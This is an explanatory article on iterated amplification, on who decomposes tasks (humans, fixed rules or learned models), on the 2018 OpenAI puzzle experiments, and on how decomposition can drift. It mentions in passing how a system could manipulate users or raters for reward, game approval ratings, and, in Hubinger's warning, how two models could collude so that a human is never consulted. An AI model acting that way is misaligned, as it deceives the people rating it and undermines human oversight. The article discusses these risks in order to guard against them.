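# Learned and Fixed Task Decomposition in Iterated Amplification

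## What is iterated amplification, and who breaks up the task?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that are too hard for people to answer or grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then trains on the combined answer until it can produce that answer without help, and the cycle repeats with the stronger AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and ran the first experiments with it at OpenAI. Some writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. It belongs to scalable oversight, a family of proposals that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it in that family with debate, in which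 AI systems argue against each other, and AI critics, which look for flaws in other systems' work.

In the original description of iterated amplification, a person breaks up the task. A programmer's rule could also do this, or a model that has learned to split tasks, perhaps in ways no person would choose. The choice affects how capable the trained system can become and how far people can vouch for it.

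### The missing training signal

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, such as correct labels to reproduce or a reward to increase. In Go, a program can produce the signal by applying the rules to check who won. For sorting photographs, people supply it by labelling them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where neither source works, such as designing a city's transit system. The problem is too large for anyone to demonstrate an excellent design or judge one reliably. Waiting to see how the city fares would give an accurate signal, but each data point takes ten years. A developer could instead reward something quick to measure, such as user-reported satisfaction, but an agent trained hard against that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

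Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough further splitting, the questions become simple enough for a person to answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. How many tasks can be split this way is an open question, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which also warns that subtasks can lose context that their solver needs.

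### The loop, step by step

A few terms recur from here on. *Decomposition* is splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. *Aggregation* is combining the answers to subquestions into an answer to the original question. The *overseer*, H, is the person who does both, or a hand-written rule standing in for that person. The *model*, X, is the AI in training. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the overseer H working with several copies of X on one question. One pass of the loop goes like this:

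1. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion, Q₁.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and poses the next subquestion, up to some fixed number.
3. H aggregates the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A). It learns to produce A directly on seeing Q, with no subquestions in between.
5. The loop repeats, and the copies that H consults are now copies of the improved X.

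The fourth step is *distillation*: training X to give in one call the answer that the slower amplified system gave.

At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones. X then learns to copy these answers too, and its training target keeps improving as it does. The collaboration does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X under H's direction do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them.

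Human time is expensive, so they add a *human predictor*, H', a second model trained to imitate H. H' produces most of the training data in H's place. It should need far fewer examples than X would need to learn the whole task from an expert, because it only has to learn which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, compares it with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which uses a neural network to suggest moves. A search procedure runs the network many times to find a better move than its first guess, and the network is then trained to predict the search's choice. The search is a fixed algorithm, and the rules of Go determine who has won. In iterated amplification, a person, H, directs the process and there is no outside score, so the goal enters only through how H splits questions and weighs the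 answers. To compare two transit designs, for example, H might ask about usefulness, cost and possible risks. Combining the answers requires H to judge which benefits count and which risks are acceptable. The model X is meant to learn those values along with the competence.

### HCH, the ideal at the end of the loop

Each version of X learns from a person who consulted earlier copies of X, which in turn learned from a person who consulted still earlier ones. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes the ideal this process is heading toward. In its example, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This arrangement is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

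Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats amplification as an operator that turns a model M into Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) moves it towards the operator's fixed point, HCH, where M already answers as Amp(M) would. Reaching that point would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with unlimited data, model size and training time, so real training can only approximate it.

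HCH also depends on how the person splits questions. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an infinite chain and none of them does any work. The subquestions have to get smaller until some copy of Hugh can answer without help. Otherwise, HCH may have several solutions, some of them bad. One reader of Christiano's post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Christiano replied that ruling out bad solutions would take work, and that he would not count on a method finding the good one by magic. Hubinger argues that if some hard problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, a system that approximates HCH will fail at them too.

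### A worked example: 384 × 19

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate the loop with long multiplication. Suppose that X can already add. It first learns some base cases, which are single-digit products and multiplication by ten. It also learns, from demonstrations, to split a multiplication into easier ones. For 384 × 19 the first two levels of splitting are:

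- 384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19
- 300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9
- 84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19

The same rules reduce the remaining products to base cases. 80 × 19 becomes 80 × 10 + 80 × 9, and 4 × 19 becomes 4 × 10 + 4 × 9. For 300 × 9, X computes 3 × 9 and multiplies by ten twice; for 80 × 9, it computes 8 × 9 and multiplies by ten once. That makes nine base-case calls to X, not counting the calls that choose the splits or add the results. The pieces sum to 7,296.

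Distillation removes the tree from the bottom up. In each round, X trains to compute in one call the products that it could previously compute only by splitting them up.

| Rounds of distillation | Products X can newly answer in one call | Calls still needed for 384 × 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | base cases only | 9: 300 × 10, 3 × 9, 27 × 10, 270 × 10, 80 × 10, 8 × 9, 72 × 10, 4 × 10, 4 × 9 |
| 1 | 300 × 9, 80 × 9, 4 × 19 | 5: 300 × 10, 300 × 9, 80 × 10, 80 × 9, 4 × 19 |
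| 2 | 300 × 19, 80 × 19 | 3: 300 × 19, 80 × 19, 4 × 19 |
| 3 | 84 × 19 | 2: 300 × 19, 84 × 19 |
| 4 | 384 × 19 | 1: 384 × 19 |

X would train on many products of each size, not just the ones in this tree. Each training answer takes fewer calls because the full tree never runs. By the time training reaches 384 × 19, X can answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 directly, so the training answer takes two multiplication calls instead of nine. Nine calls is manageable, but the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

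Evans and colleagues never ran this example, and they thought it could fail. A small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct answers, and here X has to learn from its own answers. In general, no model can compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. They hoped for a good approximation. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, similarly plays chess very well but not perfectly.

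### Four ways to assign the splitting

In the multiplication example, X learns to split tasks by copying demonstrations. This is one of four arrangements, and a restaurant kitchen can illustrate all four.

*Fixed decomposition* splits the task using a rule or procedure that training does not change, like a kitchen that works from the same printed list of jobs every evening. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites an AI pipeline that always goes through design, coding, code completion, review and testing, in that order.

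In *imitated decomposition*, a model trained to copy a human decomposer breaks up the task. In iterated amplification, that model is H', although in the 2018 experiments it copied a hand-written rule rather than a person.

*Delegated decomposition* means asking X which subquestions to pose. Christiano and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that this could be used once X is very sophisticated. It is now common practice. For example, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a language model examine a very long prompt, choose how to split it and call itself on the pieces.

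*Outcome-trained decomposition* is learned by rewarding a model when the final answer or a subtask counts as a success. This is like a restaurant owner who lets the staff divide the work however they like and pays a bonus on evenings when every plate goes out on time. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use this method to train *recursive agents*, language-model agents that can hand subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can do the same. The model decides how many subtasks to create and what each one should accomplish.

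Yang and colleagues describe a popular hybrid in which people write the outline and the model fills in the finer steps. They note that a human plan cannot adapt to the particular input, while a model may skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one.

### Who writes the steps, and does the trained model follow them?

Who chooses the subquestions during training is a separate question from whether X, after distillation, still works through those subquestions internally when it answers.

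Even if a person writes every split, X might compute its answers in some other way. Distillation trains X on questions and final answers, so that step doesn't require X to reproduce the tree. Christiano and colleagues say that the hierarchy is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that X may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving an interesting problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it all at once. Conversely, a recursive agent may invent subtasks that no person would have thought of, yet write each one in plain language that anyone can read. The computation inside a single call is harder to inspect. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how models develop their own strategies during training, encoded in billions of computations that their developers cannot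 read directly.

Researchers have studied this in multiplication. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a small language model that wrote out its partial products before answering. They gradually deleted the written steps, retraining the model as they went, until only the question and answer were left. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy without writing any steps. Without this training, the same model scored 29 per cent on four-digit numbers and zero on nine-digit ones. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used the same method to train an even smaller network on four-digit numbers, and partly worked out its internal mechanism. The network's first layer combines pairs of digits into partial products and stores them, and its second layer retrieves the ones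 that each digit of the answer needs. The network therefore still uses the partial products taught in school, but it represents the ten digits in a way that schools don't teach, as the corners of a pentagonal prism.

That result does not apply directly to iterated amplification. Deng's model learned to write out the steps of each problem before the steps were removed. In the design that Christiano and colleagues tested, a separate model, H', learns H's steps, and X trains only on questions and answers. Evans and colleagues train a single model both to split questions and to answer them, so it does see demonstrations of the steps. But when that model trains to answer in one call, its targets are also only the final answers. Whether X would learn to compute anything like H's partial products has to be tested, and the answer could differ from task to task.

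Who writes the steps matters, even though X may ignore them, because the steps determine the answers that X learns to give. Christiano and colleagues observe that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need a human decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. Without such a measure, the decomposition defines the task, so changing who splits the question can change what counts as a good answer.

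If people write the steps for breaking up a task, they may limit the system to what people know about dividing up problems. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" about the limits of hand-built knowledge strengthens this worry. A model could learn the steps instead, but people may then be unable to judge them. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that the subtasks a model invents come without correct answers to check against, and that rewarding the model for solving them does not show that they were the right subtasks to set.

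## Was the decomposition in the 2018 experiments fixed or learned?

The decomposition was a fixed rule during training, and a model learned to copy it. For each experiment, Christiano and colleagues wrote a short program to play the part of H, the overseer, so no person split any questions. They then trained the human predictor, H', to imitate that program. OpenAI said at the time that a real human would have complicated a first test and that it planned to involve people later.

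According to the paper, however, X does not have to keep the program's way of splitting questions after training, and a sufficiently capable X might one day choose the subquestions itself.

### The five puzzles

Each experiment used a puzzle about a collection of facts, such as the list of links in a network. X could see the whole collection, while H saw only the question and could look up one fact at a time. These look-ups always returned the correct answer, even when X had learned little, so they were the system's only reliable source of information about the facts.

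| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ, which sends each item to another | Where does item x end up after k applications of σ? | Do half the steps, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and definitions such as x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Find the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
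| Wildcard search | A number for every six-digit binary string | What do the numbers for all strings matching `0**1**` add up to? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Several separate trees, each with one labelled point | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Find a point between x and the label, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way, ask how far y is from there, add 1 | 24,000 |

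All five puzzles have efficient solutions, which OpenAI's researchers wrote that they "pretend we don't know". They did this to imitate the position of someone who knows how the pieces of a problem fit together but cannot solve the whole. Using H's rules alone to break any of the puzzles down to single facts would be an inefficient way to solve it.

The rule for shortest path is more complicated than the table shows, because finding the first stop on the best route is about as hard as the original question. H asks X for a first stop, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It keeps whichever is closer according to X's answers. This step improves the answer through repeated comparison but doesn't make the problem smaller. H also returns a question mark when X's answers are inconsistent, for example if x has no link to the proposed first stop.

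Training began with puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, each time X matched at least 85 per cent of its training answers. Supervised learning from correct answers needs a similar progression to learn these puzzles in reasonable time, so using one did not favour amplification.

### Permutation powering with k = 13

Take a permutation of eight items that sends 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications, written σ¹³(1). Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, H proceeds as follows:

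1. H asks X for σ⁶(1). The correct answer is 4.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(4). The correct answer is 3.
3. H looks up σ(3), which is 7, and returns 7.

X can help only if it already knows how to apply σ six times. It learned this earlier in training, from questions that H split into 3 + 3. To find σ⁶(1), H asked X for σ³(1), which is 8, and then for σ³(8), which is 4. Before that, X learned to apply σ three times from answers that H found alone by looking up three facts in a row. The exponents therefore go from 13 to 6 to 3 to 1.

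Without distillation, this tree would end in 13 look-ups, as many as applying the permutation one step at a time. Distillation reduces the work of producing a training answer for σ¹³ to two calls to X and one look-up.

The rule also affects which questions X must be trained on. If training used only large exponents, X would never learn to answer the questions with smaller exponents that H relies on. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the number of binary digits in k at random, from two to six, so that every subquestion also appeared regularly as a training question.

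### What H' learns and what X learns

Four processes ran in parallel:

- H answered a sample of questions with X's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer that H chose.
- H' trained on these records to predict H's choices.
- H' then took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
- X trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

For permutation powering, H' performs only a few operations. The system writes exponents in binary, so halving a number and rounding down removes its last digit, as when 13 (1101) becomes 6 (110) and then 3 (11). H' has to remove that digit, generate a subquestion about the same item, and copy X's answer into a second subquestion. If the removed digit was a 1, H' also looks up one more step. It never receives the whole permutation, and its network has a built-in way to copy symbols from earlier in the record.

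X has to answer 7 directly from the full permutation and the question σ¹³(1). It processes the facts with six layers of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and the question with three more. If each layer followed the permutation for one step, nine layers would cover nine steps, but questions can require up to 63. X must find a way to take many steps at once, and H's records contain no instructions for doing that within a single call.

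H' cannot learn the rule just once, because it has to react to X's answers, which change throughout training. As X improves, its mistakes become rarer and perhaps subtler. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting new examples from H and updating H'.

Mistakes can also build up from one level to the next. If X answers σ⁶ questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, both answers needed for σ¹³ will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. In the 2018 runs, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated.

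Richard Möhn later ran a much smaller version of the code to see what happens when the overseer sometimes fails. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports that X became more reliable than the overseer system that trained it. This is encouraging because it means X need not copy every failure. However, Möhn warned that such a small experiment yields few insights and that his mistakes had made some of the other results useless.

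### Thousands of splits instead of millions of answers

Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each puzzle, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. At a minute each, 24,000 calls would take a person 400 hours, and ten million labels would take more than 80 working years. X learned almost as quickly from amplification as from correct answers, which was the goal, since nobody expected amplification to do better than training on the answers themselves.

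The method reduced the number of calls to H, but X still needed a huge amount of training. Each run lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, with 50 sets of facts per batch and up to 128 questions about each set. H' and copies of X supplied the training answers.

Producing the answers that X trained on roughly doubled the computation that training required per question. Each answer took between three and ten calls to both H' and X, and X then trained on it about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so training didn't take any longer.

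Christiano and colleagues expect the basic saving to carry over to realistic tasks, although H' would need many more examples. It would have to predict how a person would split a difficult question, which is harder than predicting the choices of a simple program and might require a good language model.

### Why X is free to drop the hierarchy

Some neural networks have a built-in recursive structure that breaks problems into parts whenever they run. X has no such structure, and even in training H' splits each question only once, and X answers the parts directly. X might therefore solve the task "in a totally different way" from H, as Christiano and colleagues put it.

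The permutation above shows why they want X to have this freedom. All eight items lie on one loop, so applying σ eight times returns every item to where it started, and applying it 13 times has the same effect as applying it five times. X has access to the whole permutation and could find this shortcut. H cannot, because it looks up one fact at a time, and its rule would treat 13 the same way even if the loop had 60 items. If X had to reproduce H's tree, the method would suit only problems that people can divide efficiently as well as correctly.

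The loop is only an illustration. X might instead have learned something close to H's rule, such as working out where two, four and eight applications of σ take each item. Christiano and colleagues measured how often X was right but did not investigate how it reached its answers.

In the 2018 experiments, X neither chose subquestions nor helped to combine the answers. It could eventually choose them and help H weigh the answers, as Christiano and colleagues suggest in their transit-planning example. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also describes systems that may learn to find good subquestions and combine the answers.

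### The 2019 design: one model does everything

In the scheme that Evans and colleagues illustrated with long multiplication, a single model, M, answers questions, splits them and combines the results. Each job turns one string of text into another, so one network can learn all three, although separate networks would also work.

The 2018 researchers trained a new X for every puzzle, and most of their rules turned a question into smaller questions of the same kind. Evans and colleagues wanted M to handle many kinds of decomposition. One of their examples asks for the slope of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. M could split this into three different tasks:

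- write f as a polynomial, which gives 3x³ + x² − 2x
- differentiate it, which gives 9x² + 2x − 2
- put in x = 1, which gives 9.

The demonstrations could come from a program or from human experts. Evans and colleagues preferred to start with a program and move to people later, because people can also demonstrate tasks that nobody can write a program for. But they doubted that the way people usually work through a task would give the most useful splits. Researchers would have to find out which splits help M most and then train experts to produce them, so even a decomposition that came entirely from people would be partly designed for M.

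Evans and colleagues also hoped that M would do better on unfamiliar problems by splitting them up at test time. On a set of school mathematics problems, an ordinary Transformer had answered 76 per cent of the standard test questions correctly, but only 50 per cent of those with quantities outside the range it had trained on. M could answer easy questions in one call and use decomposition when it was unsure, so it would keep using the hierarchy that X was free to discard.

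A possible drawback of sharing one network is that training M to answer questions directly might also change how it splits them, since both tasks use the same weights. With separate networks, training X does not change H'. Evans and colleagues expected M to keep learning from demonstrations while it learned to answer directly, which might limit such changes.

### Who has built it?

Evans and colleagues were not working on these projects themselves, and in *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* they invited others to do so. Nobody appears to have published a direct implementation of the full design, but several researchers have built systems with some of the same parts.

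*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes the closest system, SECToR, which learns addition and is modelled on AlphaZero. One language model learns to add both "fast", by giving the answer directly, and "slow", by taking one step towards it. For 141 + 123, the slow step adds the last digits to get 4 and leaves the smaller problem 14 + 12. A program first supplies examples of both, with numbers of up to six digits. The model then solves longer sums by taking slow steps, trains to answer the same sums directly, and moves on to numbers one digit longer. This is the cycle that Evans and colleagues described, except that the model learns only one way to split one kind of problem.

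Errors were the main difficulty, because each round of training repeats the mistakes of the last and adds new ones. To limit them, the model took up to five slow steps and produced a full answer after each, and the system kept the majority answer. The system also solved every sum in both orders and discarded any sum whose two answers differed. With these checks, the model progressed through self-training from 6 digits to 28 before training failed at 29. The final version added numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 52 per cent at 32 digits and to zero at 35.

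Lee and Kim (2023), in *Recursion of Thought*, also trained one model to pose subquestions, answer them and combine the results, but without distillation. The model splits each problem anew every time it runs and handles each subquestion in a separate context (the text the model can see while it works). It learned how to split problems from procedures like those taught in primary school. After this training, the language model GPT-3 could multiply 16-digit numbers almost perfectly. But the skill did not extend to longer problems, as a model trained on 8-digit multiplication could not do 16-digit multiplication.

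More recent systems of this type have coped better with longer problems. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Srebro and Li trained one model on records of a methodical search for solutions to logic puzzles, and another on records from a program that solves Go exactly on a 4 × 4 board. On Go, the model that solved subtasks in separate contexts handled longer problems better than one that wrote all its reasoning in a single sequence. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues offer an explanation. A model with the whole sequence in its context can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier result that happened to match the final answer throughout training. It cannot copy that result if its context contains only the current subtask. Separate contexts were not enough for Lee and Kim's model, however.

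### No human decomposer

Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of people to decompose questions, and they write that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The results also don't show whether a model could learn the less consistent decompositions that people would produce. H' copied a rule that always splits a given type of question in much the same way, but two people planning a transit system might start from different subquestions, and one person might start differently on different days.

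Choosing what X should practise is also harder for real tasks. In the puzzles, the researchers could list every type of subquestion in advance, but a question about a transit system might lead to subquestions about interest rates, noise or commuters' habits. X needs practice with all of them before H can rely on its answers. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to assemble a suitable range of questions.

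The 2018 paper's case for optimism rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often achieve more than any of their members could alone, despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of X would have neither problem, since each is trained only to answer the question it receives. Later systems do little to test this analogy, because SECToR, *Recursion of Thought* and the 2026 logic and Go models all learned their decompositions from fixed procedures, on problems where a computer can check the answer.

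## What changes when the model takes over the decomposing?

When the model X takes over decomposing questions and combining the answers, it also sets the standard it is trained towards. Iterated amplification has no external reward function, so the goal of training is implicit in how the human expert H normally does both, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

A model that learned from H will start close to H's standard, but training no longer keeps it there. Small changes can then add up to *drift*, a growing difference between how the system decomposes tasks and how H would.

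### One solution with H, many without

Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that X answers every question exactly as H would answer it with X's help. In symbols, X = Amplify^H(X). Further training would not change the answers of any model that satisfies this equation.

Suppose also that H always reacts in the same way to the same information, and that every chain of subquestions ends after a limited number of steps. All solutions then give the same answers. The proof is by induction on depth, the number of levels of subquestions below a question:

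1. H answers some questions without consulting X. On these, every solution must give H's answer.
2. One level up, H consults X only on questions from step 1. Every solution gives H the same subanswers, so H reaches the same final answer.
3. The same reasoning then covers the next level, and every level after that.

In the permutation puzzle, H's look-ups determine the answer to every σ³ question, those answers determine the answers for σ⁶, and the σ⁶ answers determine those for σ¹³. Two solutions may work differently internally, but they must give the same answers to all of these questions.

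When X takes H's place, the equation becomes X = Amplify^X(X). X then has to respond to two new kinds of prompt, requests for a useful subquestion and requests for a final answer based on the subanswers. A model that answers "yes" to everything would have zero training error. When prompted for a subquestion, it writes "yes". A copy of the model answers "yes" to that subquestion, and the copy that combines the results also answers "yes". X is therefore trained to answer "yes" to the original question, which it already does.

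Many less silly models also satisfy the equation. A model can give any answer to a question, as long as it gives the same one when asked directly and when asked to combine subanswers, which it can do by not using the subanswers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and all of them are solutions, whereas only one was with H in place. Reliable look-ups of facts don't rule any of them out, because X doesn't have to use those either.

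A more plausible case is a model that judges transit systems only by what they cost to build. It splits every comparison of two designs into questions about the cost of tunnels, track and stations, adds up the answers and recommends the cheaper design. Its copies may estimate these costs very well. H would also have asked how many people each design serves, but with H gone, training would never penalise the model for leaving that question out.

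This argument follows from the definitions, and it shows which solutions exist but not which one a training run will reach. A model that has trained under H for a long time may well stay near H's answers after taking over. If something disturbs the model while H is in place, one perfect round of training restores the answers that H can give alone, the next round restores the level above, and so on. With X in H's place, the disturbed model may already be at another solution, in which case further training won't return it to its earlier answers.

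### Earlier versions of the argument

Part of the argument appeared in 2018, in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*. Christiano wrote there that even a fully specified H doesn't determine HCH uniquely unless the queries are "well-founded", meaning that chains of subquestions cannot go on forever. One reader, Richard Kennaway, suggested guaranteeing this by letting Hugh ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. Both were discussing a fixed human. The induction also needs that condition, and replacing the human with a model removes it.

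A budget can also end the recursion. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, describes a scheme in which each task has a limited number of calls to H. Whoever asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget it may use. Every chain of subquestions must then end, though possibly before anyone has found a good answer.

Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) uses a similar induction to study which problems amplification could solve in principle. H follows a fixed strategy, and the proof shows that the model answers a question correctly if it has answered the earlier ones correctly.

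Smaller subquestions guarantee a single solution, but they aren't always necessary. In the shortest-path puzzle, H can put its own question to X unchanged, because it compares X's first stop with a second candidate, which half the time is a random neighbour of x. Suppose x has two outgoing links, only one of them is on the shortest route, and X already knows the distance from each neighbour to y. If X never suggests the right stop, H still returns it 25 per cent of the time. Once X has learned to suggest it 25 per cent of the time, H's rate rises to 53 per cent, then to 77 and 92 per cent in the following rounds. The only stable value is 100 per cent. The correction comes from the random neighbour and the comparison of distances, both part of H's rule, and a decomposer that had drifted could drop either of them.

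### Learning to split under H's supervision

X can choose the subquestions while H still sets the standard for a good one. "What would be a useful subquestion about this transit design?" is itself a question, and X can learn to answer it the same way it learns to answer others. H might break it down by asking which effects the designer has overlooked and which of those a copy of X could estimate. X then trains on the subquestion H chooses. When X later chooses subquestions for real tasks, it draws on judgements that H supervised.

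The induction still works as long as the questions about how to split a task also get simpler until H can answer them alone. Suppose X's split compares designs on cost only. Training on these questions moves X towards splits that also cover passengers if H still supervises it, but if X supervises it instead, the cost-only split is as stable as any other.

*Meta-execution*, Christiano's proposal to carry out such decisions in very small steps, is of the supervised kind. Ought writes that H contributes only indirectly to solving the original task, but that the process "still bottoms out at H".

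Combining the answers raises the same issue. When a copy of X combines the subanswers about a transit design, it has to decide how much a quieter street is worth compared with a cheaper tunnel. If X learned that from H, the answer still reflects a person's values. Otherwise it reflects whatever weighting X ended up with, and a low training error would not show which of the two had happened.

### Where drift comes from

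Drift can begin before X takes over the decomposing, because the human predictor, H', is already a copy of H. If H' makes the same choice as H 99 per cent of the time, and an answer takes ten choices, H' will match H on all ten only about 90 per cent of the time. Some mismatches will be harmless differences in wording, but others will change the answer.

The inputs to H' also change as X changes. A later X may give longer answers, use unfamiliar concepts or make mistakes that H never dealt with, and H' then has to predict what H would have done without similar examples to learn from. New examples from H would correct bad predictions, but they cost far more to collect when H is a person than when H is a program, as it was in 2018.

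Distillation adds its own errors, which carry into the next round's subanswers. To make training steadier, Christiano and colleagues had H' consult an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 batches instead of the latest version. Early experiments suggested this helped. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps in X but only delays a slow change in one direction.

Reward can also change how the model splits questions. It reinforces whichever splits score well, whereas errors of imitation and distillation need not favour any particular way of splitting. Suppose a system earns reward when a person finds its final report convincing. Asking three copies for the advantages of a transit design, and none for its drawbacks, might produce a more convincing report than a balanced set of subquestions. Training would then make the one-sided split more common, and more accurate training would make this departure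 from H's practice worse, because the departure is what earns the reward.

### How small changes add up

Suppose that each round of training changes 2 per cent of the system's decisions about how to split questions, that the changes are independent, and that training uses no new human data. After one round, the system agrees with its original overseer on 98 per cent of decisions. After 20 rounds, it agrees on about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰). Comparing each version only with the one before would show 98 per cent agreement every time.

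This result depends heavily on the assumption that the changes in each round are independent. Agreement would stay at 98 per cent if the same 2 per cent of difficult questions changed in every round, but it would fall to 60 per cent if each round changed a different set of decisions. Disagreement also doesn't always mean a worse decision, since a trained system might find a split that H would gladly have used. The calculation shows how far a system could move from H without anyone noticing a large step, but real rates would have to come from measurement.

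### Fresh human labels

The most direct protection is to keep asking people how they would split questions and updating H' with their answers. The table below continues the example, with 2 per cent of decisions changing each round, and assumes that fresh labels then correct some share of all the changes so far.

| Share of changes repaired each round | Agreement after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
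|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| One tenth | 93% | 86% | 85% |
| Half | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Even a modest rate of repair keeps agreement with H from falling below a certain level. But with a tenth of the changes repaired, the system's choice still differs from H's on about one decision in seven.

People do not have to make every decision for this to work. Hubinger notes that the model can replace H a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and calls the result effectively the same procedure. Algebra supports this for a fixed fraction. Suppose a person makes a random 10 per cent of the decisions and the model makes the rest. If the model picks the person's split with probability p, that split appears in the training data with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. The two probabilities are equal only when p is 1, so in the ideal case the person's choice is still the only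 solution.

Asking a person only when the model has low confidence is riskier than asking at random. If the model is confident and wrong about some kind of question, people never label questions of that kind, so the mistake persists. The method therefore depends on the model having low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. Random labeling is less efficient, because people spend much of their time confirming decisions that were already good, but it also covers confident mistakes.

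Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* aims to direct human effort to where it is most useful. A second model, the adversary, predicts how good each of the main model's answers will be. When a question splits into two subquestions, the system follows up the one with the worse predicted answer. Later in training, the main model takes over from the person wherever the predicted quality is above a threshold. The adversary could also help people look for errors by showing which branches of a large tree to examine first.

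Hubinger warns that if the main model and the adversary had goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it very unlikely that the system ever consulted a person on some particular question. Even without cooperating, two models trained on similar data might share a blind spot, and the adversary would then give high scores to answers that a person would reject.

### Approval instead of imitation

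People may recognise a good way to split a question that they would not have thought of themselves. Hubinger's comparison of safety proposals includes an approval-based version of amplification, which trains the model M to produce answers that Amp(M), a human consulting M, will rate highly, rather than to imitate Amp(M). M could then come up with ideas, considerations or arguments that no human would have produced, and the same could apply to subquestions.

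Training on approval changes the ideal end point of the process from HCH, a tree made up entirely of people, to a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model trained the same way. Any argument that the result is safe therefore has to cover the models as well as the people. Hubinger thinks safety would be difficult to guarantee, especially since the models might learn to game the ratings.

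For example, a planner might rate a list of subquestions highly because it looks thorough, even though it omits the one risk that matters. How serious this is depends partly on how soon the flaw shows. Bad ideas for transit systems take years to fail, and Hubinger observes that such ideas would make approval-based training look better than it is, while bad ideas that fail quickly would make the problem obvious.

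To get HCH back, the person can decide what they would have done before seeing the model's answer, then rate the answer by how closely it matches. This removes much of the opportunity to win approval with a persuasive answer. It also removes the reason for using approval, since a better way to split the task that the person had not thought of would get a lower rating for being different.

### Spot checks

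A third protection is to check a random sample of the system's decisions. If 1 per cent of its splits are faulty, 300 random checks will find at least one faulty split with a probability of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds even if the system makes many millions of decisions, so checking a large system this way takes relatively little work.

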